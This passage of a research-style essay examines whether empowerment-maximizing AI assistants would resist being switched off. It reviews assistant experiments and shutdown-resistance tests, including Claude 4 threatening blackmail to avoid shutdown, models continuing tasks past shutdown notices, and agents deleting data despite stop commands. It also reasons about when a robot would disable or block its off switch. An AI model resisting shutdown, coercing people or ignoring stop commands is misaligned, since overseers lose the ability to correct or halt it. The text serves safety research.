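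The assistant might also use its own calculations to dismiss the press, reasoning that because the woman has 100 options, she must have pressed by mistake. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when a reasoner rejects a warning by appealing to the conclusion that the warning calls into question. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) discusses this pattern. One proposed remedy is to assess the warning without relying on the reasoning it challenges. The assistant would set aside its own count of the woman's options and judge the press by how often such assistants turn out to be faulty and how often people stop them when they are.

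Agolli does not think a warning should always prevail. An agent may have information about its errors that the part judging its reasoning can't use, and a generally reliable critic may be unreliable in the cases where the two disagree. So the important figure for the off switch is how often people are right to stop an AI whose own checks have found nothing. Agolli adds that a warning can justify checking or delay even if it doesn't settle the matter, which favours a pause. If the woman restarted a sound assistant after a tenth of the time and kept a faulty one off, the break-even chance in the example would fall from 0.7% to about 0.07%.

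Training can make an AI's doubts more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a language agent for stating confidence that matched its results. The agent learned to recognize early which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at them. It did not get better at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. Kaddour and colleagues got the most accurate estimates by asking agents to look for bugs in the work.

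An assistant's doubt about itself may not last, even if it is accurate. If an assistant is sound 99.9% of the time, a calibrated estimate of $c$ is 0.1%, which is too low for it to keep the switch in the example. A designer could make it assume a higher rate, but this would deliberately put an error in its model, which the assistant might learn to work around. Researchers could test whether doubt lasts by letting an assistant build up a long record of good service, planting a fault that its own checks miss, and then having someone press the switch. The doubt has lasted if the assistant still treats the press as a sign that it may be faulty.

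### Whether people press more when something is wrong

The example also assumes that the woman presses the switch far more often when the assistant is faulty. The nearest evidence is about why people interrupt software agents. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports findings from Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. People interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%), because the agent seemed stuck or slow (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%). Only the second reason clearly points to a problem with the agent. The first may mean that the agent was going wrong or only that the person forgot to mention something.

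Such interruptions weaken the evidence if the AI can't tell them apart from a warning. If the woman stopped a sound assistant 30% of the time, for any reason, the break-even chance of a fault would rise from 0.7% to 4%. Separate controls for "I can manage from here" and "something is wrong" would let the AI tell the two apart if people used them as intended.

The same study found that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have stepped in more because errors were more likely. But complex tasks also call for more instructions, so the pattern doesn't show that people interrupt faulty work more often than sound work of the same difficulty.

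People do try to stop agents that are visibly doing damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which an agent began deleting a Gmail inbox and kept going despite repeated commands to stop. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's working database and its backups in about nine seconds, leaving almost no time for anyone to notice and react. A press of the switch is therefore good evidence of a slow, visible fault, but the AI can infer little about fast faults when nobody presses it.

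An experiment could measure both probabilities that the example assumes. Researchers could plant faults in randomly chosen copies of an assistant, give each user a faulty or sound copy without saying which, and compare how often users pressed the switch on each kind. Some of the faults should be hard to notice, such as no longer mentioning half of the places the user could go. If users stopped copies with those faults only as often as sound ones, a press would give the assistant no evidence about that kind of fault, and its doubt about whether it had such a fault would give it no reason to wait for a press.

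## What tests of assistants and of shutdown have shown

Researchers have trained assistants to raise a person's power in simulated grids, a kitchen game, a spacecraft game and a code editor. The assistants were often useful, but none of them could affect its own shutdown. Other researchers have tested how language models respond to being shut down, but nobody had trained those models to maximize empowerment.

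### Early assistants in games

Du and colleagues counted how often an assistant could free their simulated person from the blocks. With four blocks around the person, an assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials. An assistant that inferred goals succeeded in only half of the trials if it treated every square as a possible goal. When it succeeded, the person reached the goal in 2.3 steps on average. The average was 4.8 steps with the empowerment maximizer, because it had no way to predict which path the person would use.

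Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with two software copilots, neither of which could see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received a small bonus for the player's empowerment. Many said the second copilot steadied the craft. They also rated their control over the craft higher with it, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. In both tests, the assistant measured empowerment over a fixed number of steps and had no off switch.

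When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot hovered instead of letting the player land. This is the closest any of these assistants came to the predicted conflict. It shows that such an assistant can override a choice that uses up options, but not that it would do so to keep itself running, because the copilot could not predict or prevent its own shutdown.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues made the grid harder by using up to ten blocks. Their assistant, which maximized effective empowerment, did much better on the crowded grids than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse there than random moves. They also tested their assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. In a cramped kitchen with a simulated cook, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random and 39 when it tried to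 infer the cook's reward.

This assistant had a discount factor of 0.9, so it looked roughly ten steps ahead. When Myers and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, it did far worse on the grids, which supports the earlier point that a short-sighted assistant is also a worse one. This assistant had no off switch either. Myers and colleagues warn that such an assistant could hinder people who want children, because a family with a child has fewer holiday choices.

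### A coding assistant that stops at decision points

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea of empowerment to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong guess, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and then stops.

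Their method, called Empower, starts from finished programs. It picks a random point in a program and asks a language model how likely each next token is, a token being a word or part of a word. It then selects the longest stretch of the real program that the model finds predictable enough:

$$i^{*} = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens, $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability the model assigns them, and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta$ at 0.32, the whole stretch must have a probability of at least about 0.80. Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, and the fourth has 0.4. The first three together have a probability of about 0.90, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.36, so the stretch ends after the third. The assistant trains on many such stretches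 and learns to write each one and then stop.

Typing predictable text gives a programmer little empowerment because it has little influence over what the program becomes. If the assistant types that text, the programmer's next action is a real choice. The method estimates effective empowerment with a discount factor of zero, so it considers only the next step. The estimate also doesn't measure how much a choice matters. An arbitrary variable name counts as much as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm, just as the lamps in the locked room counted as much as places to go.

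Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, using language models to simulate the programmer. They compared it with the same assistants without training, with or without a cap on length, and with versions trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

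| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row, although its lead in the fifth is within the margin of error. The simulated Llama programmer accepted suggestions more often from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens than from Empower, but solved fewer problems with the untrained one.

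Eighteen people then each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was trained with Empower, at a looser threshold of 4. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 participants, or 78%, said they would rather use the Empower assistant ($p = 0.015$). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted about a quarter fewer characters per accepted suggestion. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

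The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may therefore have preferred it partly because it interrupted less, regardless of where its suggestions ended. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, in the simulations, assistants trained to write short stretches of fixed length solved fewer problems. In a summary for the 2026 ICML conference, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work.

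When the assistant hands back control at a decision point, it gives up only the next decision and stays on, so the handover only resembles deference. The programmer can end the session at any time. The assistant can only suggest text, and its training never compares a session that continues with one that has ended. Two premises of the argument that an assistant may resist shutdown therefore don't hold for this one, which doesn't count the person's later options or predict when the person will stop.

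### A robot with a key and an assistant that could freeze a bystander

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested their metric of human power in a small gridworld. A locked door separated a simulated person from a goal that the robot did not know. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and learned by trial and error which actions increased the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

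This assistant, with a discount factor of 0.99, was the most farsighted of the group, but it had no off switch. Adding one might not have caused a conflict, because once the robot had opened the door and moved aside, the person would have lost nothing by switching it off. A switch would have tested the theory only if the person could press it before the robot had opened the door. Heitzig and Potham leave larger tests to a companion paper to their 2026 work.

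In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an assistant shared a five-by-five grid with a user and a bystander. The assistant maximized the user's empowerment, measured three steps ahead and added up over each run, and ignored the bystander's. In one version, it could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time.

Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. In the version with freezing, the empowerment maximizer reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 of 100 random layouts, and an assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 96. They suggest that the empowerment maximizer had less reason to freeze the bystander because it planned on the assumption that the bystander would move at random. In Salge's video game, the same assumption had made the companion more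 wary.

The person the assistant froze was a bystander rather than the user, and could not switch it off. If a bystander could switch it off, the assistant would have a stronger reason to resist. It counts only the user's options, so keeping the bystander's switch working would add nothing to its score, and it would have reason to disable the switch however unlikely the bystander was to press it.

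| Test | Whom the assistant helped | How far ahead it looked | Could it affect its own shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Simulated people and 20 players | A fixed number of steps | No |
| Myers and colleagues | Simulated people | Discount factor of 0.9 | No |
| Ellis and colleagues | Simulated programmers and 18 people | One step | No |
| Heitzig and Potham | A simulated person | Discount factor of 0.99 | No |
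| Yang and colleagues | A simulated user | Three steps, added up over each run | No |

These results support the premise that an empowerment-trained assistant can widen a person's options. No published study appears to have tested whether such an assistant would resist being shut down, so that remains a prediction.

### Language models that kept working

Tests of shutdown itself have used general language models, which their developers trained to follow instructions and complete tasks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports two of them. In a 2025 test by Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model left the off switch working and resisted by threatening to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

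In the other test, from 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models each work through a list of maths problems, requesting every new one. Partway through, each model learned that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Resistance rates changed greatly when the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown. GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When the researchers explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the work, Grok 4's rate fell only to 67%. It fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

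Benavoli and colleagues interpret the behaviour as a system getting around a shutdown to finish its task. They also cite the finding that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually outrank a user's requests, than when it was in the user's message.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives more weight to unclear instructions. The researchers had asked the models to solve the problems, and nothing suggested that shutdown had any purpose beyond interrupting that work. In a follow-up, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told each model that they would wipe it and replace it with a more capable one, which should have increased resistance in a model that valued its own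 survival.

The two explanations are compatible, since a model may finish its task because it has not understood that shutdown comes first. Unclear wording explains the behavior of GPT-5 and o3 well, since both almost always complied once told to. It explains less well the effect of the system prompt and the behavior of Grok 4, which resisted in two thirds of runs even after the researchers had said that shutdown should interrupt the task. Researchers could test which explanation is right by sometimes announcing the shutdown after the last problem. If models resisted only while problems remained, even under clear instructions, the unfinished task would be the more likely cause.

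*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the 13 models gave little sign of resisting. The three that did resist were all released in 2025, and later models may behave differently. The results bear on empowerment only by showing that a system can get around a shutdown without anyone having trained it to preserve itself. They do not test whether resistance grows as the AI becomes more useful to a person or plans further ahead.

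### An experiment that would test the theory

A suitable experiment could start from Heitzig and Potham's gridworld but use doors that close as soon as the robot lets go of them. The robot would then stay useful, and the person would lose options whenever it stopped. A switch on the wall would turn the robot off for good, and the robot could disable the switch without penalty.

The experimenters would vary how many outcomes the robot makes possible, its discount factor, and the chance that the simulated person presses the switch at each step. A robot that adds up empowerment in bits should disable the switch when the chance of a press is above the value in the table. As in the ten-step example, the person can reach two other outcomes with the robot off.

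| Outcomes with the robot on | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 6.5% | 0.59% |
| 8 | 16% | 1.8% | 0.16% |
| 64 | 0.89% | 0.10% | 0.009% |

For each entry, some robots would face a chance of a press equal to half the limit, and others one and a half times the limit. If the theory is right, the first group should leave the switch alone and the second should disable it. The robots should learn by trial and error, as Heitzig and Potham's did, because calculating the best policy exactly would only confirm the arithmetic. Learning by trial and error makes the smallest limits hard to test, because at 0.009% a robot would experience a press only about once in 11,000 steps. A robot that maximizes its score only softly would also change its behaviour gradually as the chance rose, disabling the switch about half the time at the limit.

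Ending each training run when the robot stops could distort the result, because the program would score the rest of the person's life as zero even though she can still reach two outcomes. With eight outcomes and a discount factor of 0.9, that mistake alone would lower the limit from 1.8% to 1.2%. The program should therefore keep measuring the person's options after a shutdown.

The experimenters would also need to watch for resistance that leaves the switch intact. Some of Yang and colleagues' assistants blocked the bystander by standing on its goal or in a narrow gap, and a robot could block the way to a switch in the same way. A second switch that only turns a lamp on and off would serve as a control. The robot has no reason to disable that switch, so if it disabled both equally often, it would probably be doing so by accident rather than to avoid being shut down.

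Replacing the permanent switch with a pause button would test the reply that a robot with a better measure would accept being paused. In the two-button model, the horizon should then hardly matter under either measure, but the amount of pausing the robot accepts should depend on which measure it uses. Suppose the robot quadruples the person's options, a working button doubles them, and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot using Heitzig and Potham's metric with $\alpha = -1$ should keep the button if it spends less than about 34% of its time paused, and disable it if it spends more. For a robot that adds up bits, the threshold should be about 51%.

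Simulated people suit the first version because the experimenters can set the chance of a press directly. Real users would decide when to press, and they would probably press less often when the robot helped them more. A later study with real users would therefore have to measure the chance of a press at each level of usefulness before comparing the robot's behaviour with the limits.
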